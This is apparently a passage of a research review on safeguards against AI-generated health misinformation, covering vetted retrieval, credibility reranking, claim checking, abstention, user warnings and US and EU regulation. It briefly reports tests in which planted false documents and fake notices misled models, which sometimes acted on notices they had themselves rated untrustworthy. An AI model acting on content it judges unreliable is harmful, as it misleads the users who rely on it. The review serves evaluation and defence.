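### Searching only vetted sources

The simplest safeguard is to keep bad pages out of the index. A system that searches only medical papers or official guidelines can't retrieve a supplement shop's page.

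Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, gave GPT-4 a searchable collection of abstracts from 126,984 peer-reviewed papers. They asked it to judge 500 claims from social media and news outlets, half of them false, such as the claim that chewing raw onions prevents COVID-19. GPT-4 got 85.6% right without the collection and 94.6% with it. Two more elaborate versions, which also graded the retrieved documents and the draft answer, got about 97% right, making about 14 errors compared with 72 for GPT-4 without the collection.

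This is one of the better results for any safeguard against health misinformation, but COVID-19 was a favourable subject because researchers have published far more papers on it than on home remedies such as duct tape for warts.

"Vetted" can also mean very different things. The collection in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) combines 23.9 million PubMed articles, textbooks and clinical guidelines with 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia. Guide-RAG, described in *Demo* (2025), compared several collections for questions about long COVID, ranging from a single guideline to a web search limited to peer-reviewed publications. A single guideline is unlikely to contradict itself, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

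*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that reviewers judged 91.5% of answers from the open web to address the question, compared with 48.5% of answers from a curated collection. When the collection had nothing on a subject, the answer usually stated this. Among answers that did address the question, the two methods were about equally accurate (89% and 85%, not a significant difference), and the curated answers more often had relevant sources (78% against 65%).

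If both systems are about 87% accurate, then out of 100 questions the curated system gives 42 accurate answers and 6 inaccurate ones, while the web system gives 80 accurate answers and 12 inaccurate ones. The curated system misleads half as many people, but about half of its users get no answer and have to look elsewhere. These rates may not hold for health questions.

Sources also need to be checked more than once, because a published paper can later be retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how two AI tools for searching scientific papers handled a retracted article. Consensus returned it with no sign of the retraction. SciSpace had probably stored an earlier copy, and when library staff asked its chatbot about a retraction, it replied that the paper didn't discuss one.

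Some papers should never have passed review. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a check of 97.1 million references that found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked the reference list, though the paper's findings may still be true.

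A collection also goes out of date unless someone updates it. The papers in Li and colleagues' collection stop at the start of 2024. One of the two best versions of their system searches the open web whenever the retrieved papers look irrelevant. This fills gaps in coverage, but it lets in unvetted pages on the questions with the least vetted evidence. The relevance test was also loose, because they prompted GPT-4 to accept any document containing keywords related to the question.

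### Ranking by credibility and accuracy

A system can rank weak pages lower instead of excluding them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each page's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated pages 0.30. A blog with a similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 0.45 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.54.

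They tested this with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of top-five results on the right topic rose from 48% to 72%, but the misleading share fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of 50 places to 14. The misleading share fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. One likely reason is that the method reorders only the 15 documents most similar to the query. If few of those come from trusted sources, a misleading page can stay in the top five despite its low weight.

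The method also depends on accurate source labels. Misleading documents were harder to demote when they carried the label of a more reliable source. Giving peer-reviewed papers a high weight would also have promoted the one that described bixonimania, the invented eye disease, as an emerging condition.

Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, score what a page claims rather than who published it. Their method has five steps:

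1. Search PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, for articles on the user's question, and split them into sentences.
2. Score each sentence by its similarity to the question, with a penalty if it doesn't name the same diseases and medicines, and keep the best ten.
3. Have a language model write a 64-word answer from those sentences, with references. The researchers call this text GenText.
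4. Compare each web page with GenText. One score, called stance, measures how far the page agrees with it, and another measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. Both run from 0 to 1.
5. Combine these scores with the page's topicality, which is its BM25 score for the question.

The weights that worked best in a small trial were

factual accuracy = 0.65 × stance + 0.35 × similarity

final score = 0.45 × topicality + 0.55 × factual accuracy.

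An example with invented scores, and with topicality rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compares two pages on zinc in pregnancy. The page that promises heavier babies has a topicality of 0.9, a stance of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8, which give it a factual accuracy score of 0.345 and a final score of 0.59. The page that reports little or no benefit has a topicality of 0.7, a stance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, which give it a factual accuracy score of 0.865 and a final score of 0.79. Topicality alone would have put the false page first. Similarity doesn't help to separate the pages, because a false page uses much the same vocabulary as a true one, so the difference in factual accuracy comes from stance.

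The researchers tested the method on the TREC 2020 collection of COVID-19 news and on CLEF eHealth, a collection of general health pages. The table gives scores for the top five results on a measure that rewards pages for being both relevant and credible.

| Method | COVID-19 news | General health pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.144 | 0.105 |
| Best earlier method | 0.192 | 0.182 |
| GenText written by Llama 3 | 0.230 | 0.215 |

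The best earlier method compares pages with scientific papers, without generating text. It accounts for more than half of the improvement over BM25, so most of the benefit seems to come simply from checking pages against research.

Upadhyay and Viviani measured how well pages were ranked, not the accuracy of answers written from them. They also used assessors' judgments of credibility as a stand-in for truth. The greatest danger in the method is a mistaken GenText, which would make the system promote pages that share the mistake and demote pages that correct it. For example, a GenText written from the older zinc review would favour pages that recommend zinc. The researchers acknowledge that their accuracy score only approximates truth, and that a model told to use only the supplied sentences may not do so. Their example GenText correctly rejects the idea that 5G antennas cause COVID-19, but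 adds an irrelevant sentence about 5G and data security.

Another approach is to train the search model itself. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) describes training that moves factual evidence closer to the query and subjective or contradictory text further away. If the contradictory text is a correction of misinformation, this training could cause the model to rank it lower.

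In their audit, Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited slightly less credible sources than those in its ordinary search results, despite Google's strict ranking standards for health.

### Drawing on several independent pages

When a system reads several pages, the accurate ones can outweigh a false one, provided the pages don't all come from the same source. Suppose it reads five pages, and each has a 0.2 probability of being false.

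| Outcome | Five independent pages | Five copies of one source |
|---|---|---|
| At least one page is false | 67% | 20% |
| Most pages are false | 5.8% | 20% |
| All five are false | 0.03% | 20% |

If each of five pages independently has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the chance that all five are is 0.03% (0.2⁵). A model that follows the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 20% if it relied on one page. If three of the five pages copy the same source, this benefit disappears, because most of the pages are false whenever that source is.

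Pooling also works only when most pages are right, as Amirshahi and colleagues showed in tests of mixed passages. If each of five independent pages has a 60% chance of being false, the majority will be false 68% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single page. This matters because the questions models get wrong tend to be those with few correct search results.

It is hard to tell from web pages alone whether they are independent of each other, because ten publishers may each reword the same press release. A better system would trace each page back to the studies behind it and count the studies. That is difficult when a page lists no references, as was the case for most of the sources ChatGPT cited in Jacques and colleagues' audit.

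### Finding contradictions and showing them

Following the majority hides the disagreement from the reader. A system can instead look for contradictions and report them.

*Contradictions in Context* (2025), another version of Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues' study of patient questions about medicines, describes how they detected contradictions between abstracts. Their program splits two abstracts into sentences and keeps the pairs that are close in meaning. A classifier trained on medical text then estimates the probability that one sentence in each pair contradicts the other. The highest probability becomes the score for the two abstracts.

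This rule makes false alarms likely. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of pairs, and two abstracts have ten pairs to compare, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. By the researchers' counts, 56% of abstracts had an average contradiction score of 0.6 or more against the other abstracts for the same question. Medical papers may disagree that often, but the classifier may also be flagging differences that aren't contradictions, such as a drug that works in adults and not in children. Either way, a health product that showed a warning for every flagged contradiction would show one on most answers, and readers would soon ignore the warnings.

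Sorting the contradictions by type would help. *ConflictRAG* (2026) presents a system that separates conflicts of fact, time and opinion before trying to resolve them. The two Cochrane reviews of zinc are a conflict of time because the newer one replaces the older, so an answer shouldn't present them as two sides of a debate.

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks for conflicts between documents before anyone asks a question. When someone adds a document to the collection, a language model compares it with similar passages already there, and the user settles any conflict before the new passage is added. In a test on documents with contradictory revisions, this cut the share of affected questions with contaminated passages from 85% to 18%. A second check, during retrieval, puts a warning beside the answer if the top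 passages still conflict.

These were general documents rather than health pages, and the improvement depends on a person who knows which version is right. A hospital could assign a pharmacist to check its own collection, but nobody can check the whole web. The warning is easier to offer to the public, but by itself it presents lay readers with a dispute they can't settle. A useful warning would also have to show which side has the better evidence.

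### Having the model judge credibility first

A developer can also have a model rate each page before using it. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), an evaluator model gives every document a credibility score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested this on general questions, adding three false documents per question that supported the same wrong answer. In one version, they set the scores themselves, giving 10 to Wikipedia pages and 1 to the false documents. That version shows the best the method could do, since a real evaluator has to work out which documents are false.

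A low credibility rating helps only if it changes what the model does next. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate the credibility of 196 false notices from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked the model to act on the notice, for example by making a payment or changing a calendar. When models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still acted on it in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

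Asking for the rating still made most models safer, and a general warning about false information helped further. The table shows how often each model acted on false and genuine notices.

| Model | False: no rating (%) | False: rating first (%) | False: rating and warning (%) | Genuine: rating first (%) | Genuine: rating and warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48 | 29 | 7 | 89 | 48 |
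| Gemma 2 27B | 97 | 72 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 75 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 83 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

With the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash became the safest of the five models, but it also failed to carry out about half of the genuine requests. A health product with a similar problem might ignore a real drug recall. Fine-tuning two of the models on examples of false and genuine notices protected them better against real scams and false claims, though the protection weakened when the researchers left out the rating step.

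None of this work tested health answers, and following a user's direct request differs from summarising a page. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a model will disregard a page it has rated unreliable. Removing low-rated pages before the model writes its answer would be safer, although this would also remove any good pages with unfairly low ratings.

### Checking and rewriting each statement

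After a model drafts an answer, a system can check each claim in it. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a draft into its smallest verifiable claims, such as that trastuzumab is a treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer. There are about seven per answer. For each claim, the system searches a collection of medical guidelines again and labels the claim true or false. It rewrites the false claims, rechecks them up to three times, and then revises the whole answer. Running a new search for each claim worked better than reusing the passages used to write the draft.

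Medically trained raters compared the answers before and after checking by GPT-4o.

| Questions | False claims caught (%) | Answers improved (%) | Answers made worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to design the system) | 78 | 20 | 8 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47 | 10 | 0 |
| Real cases from a hospital cancer board | 46 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Neurology | 52 | 7.7 | 3 |

The system improved more answers than it damaged and rarely flagged a true claim. But it missed about half of the false claims on questions the researchers had not used to design it. The paper's headline figure, detection of 80% of hallucinations, comes from a different model, MedGemma, on the questions used to design the system.

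Checking also took about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as writing the first draft, which adds cost and delay. A cheaper alternative is to have the model criticise and revise its own draft. On a test of adherence to medical guidelines, this raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 28.3, while claim-by-claim checking raised it to 26.5. For a small Llama model, claim-by-claim checking was clearly better.

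The researchers used trusted guidelines and clinical questions, so their results don't show how well the system would work with web pages. *VerifAI* (2026), for example, describes a biomedical search engine that checks each generated statement against the retrieved evidence, so a claim copied from a false page would pass the check.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026) adds a knowledge graph as an outside reference. The graph is a database of relations, such as which drug treats which disease. It could expose false claims on a page, but such graphs are incomplete, so a claim may be true even if the graph doesn't include it.

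Even a supported and accurate claim may not apply to the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that judging whether it does requires information about a source's study design, date and population. Checking the claims in an answer also doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out.

### Declining to answer

If the evidence is poor, it may be best not to answer. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining to answer does neither. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when *p* − 9(1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must be above 0.9. A much lower *p* would be enough for a question about sore muscles, where a mistake does little harm.

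*EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have declined. Explicitly offering models an option to abstain may help. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, reports that most models' measured uncertainty rose when "abstain" was one of the choices.

A system also needs to distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. If five studies favour a treatment and five oppose it, the system should tell the reader about the disagreement. If there are no studies, it has no evidence to report. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) proposes a method for general questions that tracks the balance and total amount of evidence. A system using this method then answers the question, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

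Kan (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a method that decides how to handle each claim in an answer separately. An answer about a medicine might state the dose plainly, attach a condition to the advice on pregnancy, report conflicting evidence about an interaction and withhold a fourth claim. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a similar approach to scientific questions, in which a separate model checks each part of a claim against the evidence.

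On 319 test questions, Kan's system made no unsupported critical claims. When it stated every claim instead of selecting among them, 8.8% of the critical claims lacked support. With selection, it kept 99.7% of the usable claims and chose the right type of response 90% of the time.

These results are much weaker than they look. An automatic procedure labelled the correct responses, and a human review confirmed only 73 of 100 labels. A rule that used the type of question and no evidence chose the right response 89% of the time. None of the 319 questions required the system to decline to answer. Kan tested declining separately by removing all the evidence, which is the easiest case to recognise. A page that confidently makes a false claim is harder to recognise, and the system might accept it because a single strongly supporting passage is enough to approve a claim.

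In practice, Google rarely declines health questions. It removed some overviews on liver tests, but users could get around this by rewording the search. OpenAI says it trains its products to encourage users to seek professional advice, but this does not replace declining to answer, because a model can add that encouragement to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

Declining to answer can also do harm, because a person with no doctor may turn to a worse source. A partial answer is often better. For example, the system could tell a pregnant woman who asks about zinc what the trials found without recommending a dose.

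## Warnings, user guidance and duties on providers

No safeguard inside a system catches every bad answer, so researchers and regulators have also proposed measures aimed at users or providers. Warnings leave users to check the answers, though they often can't judge medical evidence, while duties on providers move some of that work to companies, regulators or courts.

### Warnings that AI can be wrong

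Chatbots often display a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning has more effect. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual short warning at the bottom of a chat window. The other four first read a set of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text by probability.

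Everyone then saw the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and rated their trust and confidence from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Usual line only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), a moderate effect. Confidence did not change significantly, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, even though both used health examples. Explaining why the risks arise made no clear difference.

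The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and help living with a condition. They did not change people's preference for chatbots as companions.

The effects depended on how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two test questions. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most among those who knew least, which narrowed the gap with better-informed people. The cards raised confidence only among people who knew more. The researchers ran at least ten tests of this kind, and only the result on confidence would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

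Because every group saw the usual line, the experiment can't show whether that line has any effect. Participants also rated the importance of each card shortly before they rated their trust, so some may have given the lower trust ratings they thought were expected.

### Why lower trust is not better judgement

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a user who can't tell right from wrong accepts four in five. The user accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If a warning lowers the share accepted to three in five, the user accepts 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The user has avoided 2 wrong answers but missed 18 right ones. The warning therefore helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. A user with better judgement would reject more of the wrong answers and still accept the right ones.

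Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones, so their experiment can't show whether judgement improved. Higher confidence would not have shown this either, because confident people can be wrong. The researchers suggest that the cards moved less-informed people towards the better-calibrated views of those who knew more about AI. That is plausible, but nobody established that the better-informed group trusted AI the right amount.

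The participants' comments suggest why a warning may not help. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Others discounted the examples, including one who thought the answers on the cards were worse than the ones they usually got because they paid for ChatGPT. Displays that highlight uncertainty have a similar weakness, since they can change how much people trust an answer without helping them find the errors.

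Users also have to notice a warning. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports that Google plays down its safety warnings on medical answers, although the company has said that overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that 89.4% of overviews for searches about baby care and pregnancy contained no advice such as seeing a doctor. Adding that advice to every overview would be easy, but a line that appears on every answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

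### Teaching people what to ask

Guidance can be more specific than a warning. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short tip could help lay people get better answers about cancer screening.

Researchers first sent 2,160 prompts of their own to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large. Raters scored the answers against standards for health information, such as whether an answer gives numbers for benefits and harms and describes the quality of the evidence. Precise prompts, such as one asking for the absolute effect of screening, produced better answers than vague ones. But even with the best prompts, GPT-3.5 and Gemini earned less than half of the available points.

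In the second part, 300 people asked one of the three models their own questions about breast or prostate cancer screening. Half of them, chosen at random, first read the OARS rule, a reminder to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these are ("steady").

Without the reminder, people typed prompts of about seven words, and the answers earned 17% of the points on one scale and 13% on the other. The reminder lengthened the average prompt by only about one word. It raised scores on both scales, but the answers remained far below the standard, and the reminder accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variation between them.

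The low scores partly reflect the task. The researchers asked people to find out about screening in general, but two-thirds of the points on the stricter scale depended on details about a particular test, such as mammography. The models are also old. A more lasting concern is that, in the group without the reminder, people who often used chatbots for health got worse answers than others with similar education and general chatbot experience, which suggests that practice alone may not teach people what to ask.

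The reminder helps against omissions, which are the hardest fault to find by checking links. A woman who asks how likely each outcome is may learn how many women in 1,000 get a false alarm. But she still can't tell whether the number is right, and if the system has retrieved a page with a wrong figure, her question may lead it to repeat that figure.

Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that developers could also build the rule into a system's instructions. Users would then not have to remember it, and it would help those who ignore tips. They caution that full automation could make people less involved in their own decisions.

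### Having the system ask first

Users also leave out facts about themselves. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, omitting one detail about a headache changed the advice from seeking emergency care to lying down. A system can reduce this problem by asking for the details.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a Google Research chatbot that asks users questions as well as answering theirs. The researchers developed it through interviews with 33 people. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In the second, the chatbot put its questions inside long answers, and only one participant in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The final version keeps its questions in the main conversation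 and shows its best answer so far in a separate column.

The researchers then asked 130 US adults to try both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions, in random order. Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. When people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, conversations averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini.

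Participants preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, relevant questions, understanding of their goals and answers tailored to their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, progress towards their goal or which system to use next time.

These results all concern preferences. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct, or whether anyone made better decisions or became healthier. The preferred answers may not be more accurate. In earlier work that the paper cites, models performed worse after researchers told them to ask clarifying questions. The new layout may also explain some of the preference.

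A system that asks the user questions before answering takes over part of the job of deciding what is relevant. If a woman with an injured toe wants to remove a splinter, asking whether she has diabetes could matter more than any link. But the questions don't protect her from a false page, because the system can still retrieve one however much she tells it.

### Harm that nobody records

There is very little evidence on how many people are injured by wrong AI answers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that this gap is itself dangerous, because nobody can correct harm they can't see.

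A doctor's advice goes into a patient's notes, a drug injury can lead to a report to regulators, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view. By contrast, a conversation with a commercial chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company, and outsiders have no general channel for reporting or studying it. Users may not report harm either, because a fluent answer gives no sign that anything is wrong. Someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. Even in the bromide case, where the patient did make the connection, his doctors could not see what ChatGPT had told him.

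The argument is somewhat overstated for chatbots that keep a history, since a patient can show an old conversation to a doctor. It is stronger for search summaries, which can change between searches and which few people would think to save.

The table lists the main recommendations and where each would put the work of checking.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Give people access to records of their own health conversations | AI companies | The user's doctor, afterwards |
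| Report and investigate harmful answers, as with drug injuries | AI companies | Investigators, afterwards |
| Let independent researchers study live systems | AI and social media companies | Researchers, continuously |
| Label AI-made health content and restrict its spread until experts vet it | Social media companies | Experts, before it spreads |
| Answer health questions only from vetted sources | AI and search companies | Medical bodies, before the answer |
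| Be cautious and read the original sources | Users | Users |
| Make providers liable for harmful medical guidance | Lawmakers | Courts, afterwards |

DeVerna and colleagues see a role for caution by users but don't rely on it, because they think the public is poorly equipped to assess medical content. They want companies to make answers reliable before anyone sees them.

A reporting system would address the gap most directly. It could show which products and topics lead to injuries, and doctors could contribute cases that patients would not report. It would miss people who never suspect the chatbot, and it couldn't give a rate of harm unless companies also disclosed how many health questions their chatbots answer. Companies that report on themselves have a reason to define harm narrowly, which is why DeVerna and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to their data. The European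 Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers such access, but they say that compliance has fallen well short of the law. Wider access would also expose sensitive health conversations unless the rules specify who may see them and how to protect them.

Restricting answers to vetted sources would spare users the most checking. Some people would get no answer, as happens with other curated collections, and a model can still misreport a vetted page. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent errors, but an injured user would need a record of the answer to prove a case, so liability depends on better records.

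### Switching off summaries for risky questions

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable AI Overviews when a question becomes too complex or risky, or to have them decline to answer and refer the user to a doctor. Users can scroll past an overview but can't turn the feature off themselves, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*.

Google already withholds some of the overviews it generates. The audit of baby-care and pregnancy searches found 157 hidden overviews and 1,272 displayed ones. Of the hidden overviews, 16% were barely relevant to the search, compared with about 1% of the displayed ones. The hidden overviews also often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material, so Google seems to have withheld at least some that it was right to withhold.

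Google's removals after The Guardian's reports in January 2026 were much narrower. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that the removals covered only specific phrases about liver tests. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that The Guardian's own article became the top result for several searches. In those searches, a patient trying to understand a blood test would first have found a news story about Google instead of an explanation.

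That example illustrates the main objection to switching off summaries, that it removes useful answers along with bad ones. The audit by Agnoli and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Overviews scored 52.4% on accuracy and completeness for high-risk questions, 43.4% for medium-risk ones and 26.7% for low-risk ones. Much of the high-risk score came from sending people to emergency care, but without those points it was still 35.9%, compared with 22.5% for low-risk questions. If Google switched off overviews for every high-risk question, it would remove many that tell people to get help quickly. However, a few overviews for possible emergencies failed to give that advice, and Agnoli and colleagues think any such failure may be unacceptable.

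Scores fell from 76.7% for simple questions to 35.7% for complex ones, but a rule against showing overviews for complex questions would remove most overviews, because 78% of the questions in the audit counted as complex. The researchers also defined complexity by how many marking criteria physicians had written for a question, which Google can't know for a live search.

A narrower rule, under which Google withholds detailed treatment advice but still tells users to call an ambulance, would fit the evidence better. The audit classed both possible emergencies and questions that needed a detailed answer as high risk, but Overviews for the second group far more often made claims that physicians had warned against.

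The evidence conflicts on whether users would see more credible pages without overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five ordinary results were slightly more credible than the pages overviews cited. In the baby-care audit, low-credibility sites such as social media and online shops made up 35% of ordinary results but only 17% of overview sources, though that audit looked further down the results and counted only the most frequently linked sites. Either way, users without an overview have to choose and interpret pages themselves, so removing overviews prevents some errors but leaves users with more of the checking.

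### Medical device law

In the United States, the main legal question is whether a chatbot counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration would regulate. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) notes that a company using such a disclaimer is marketing its product as a wellness tool. The disclaimer therefore both warns users and helps the company argue that device rules don't apply.

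Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that a disclaimer should not determine whether a chatbot is legally a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from what the company knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and the paper argues that a product without restrictions to prevent its use for diagnosis is in effect intended for that use.

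The argument is more convincing for a product that reads a user's medical records than for a general search summary. Search companies have always known that people look up symptoms, so if that knowledge were enough to make a product a medical device, ordinary search engines might qualify too.

The FDA has so far moved towards lighter rules for low-risk products. *Digital Health Policy*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes two guidance documents from January 6, 2026 that relax restrictions on wearables and other products the agency considers low-risk, and that also address chatbots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the agency's 2026 update only partly resolves the lack of clarity about wellness chatbots and similar products.

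On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It asked for comments on assessing risk, evaluating products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework that accounts for how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that only gives information would rank low on independence, but a wrong answer about a drug interaction could still be very serious.

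The Chamber wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the agency to hold developers responsible for safety, because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments in all. The discussion paper is not a rule, and it concerns devices, so it does not by itself bring general chatbots or AI Overviews under FDA control.

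State laws fill little of the gap. According to the Petrie-Flom article, 48 states have enacted more than 200 AI statutes, most of them about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. A December 2025 presidential order authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

Medical device law in the European Union and the UK also depends on a product's intended purpose, which both define mainly by what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and marketing. A general chatbot is therefore likely to fall outside those rules if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and platforms to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. These labels can help people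 who come across a health claim on social media, but they do little for people who ask a chatbot a question, because they already know that AI wrote the answer and need to know whether it is true.

### Liability and the FTC inquiry

A US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It remains unsettled whether the law also protects a company whose AI writes the answer. DeVerna and colleagues want lawmakers to remove that protection for harmful AI-generated health content. They also want to extend the malpractice rules for doctors to chatbots that give medical guidance.

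In May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating untrue statements about certain publishers in its AI Overviews. DeVerna and colleagues explain that the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite sources instead of just pointing to them. The court also held that advising users to verify the results does not remove Google's responsibility for them. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health, but the same reasoning could apply to a summary that misstates a drug's risks.

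The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas, which seek information about possible consumer protection violations, including documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the subpoenas cover marketing materials and that the agency planned to make executives testify.

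These reports don't mention the accuracy of health answers. The request for marketing materials could still matter to patients if it leads the FTC to compare companies' promises about health products with how those products perform. Like the state attorneys general's suits against OpenAI, the inquiry concerns how companies treat consumers, not where their answers come from. The reported subpoenas went to OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, whose overviews appear without users asking for them.
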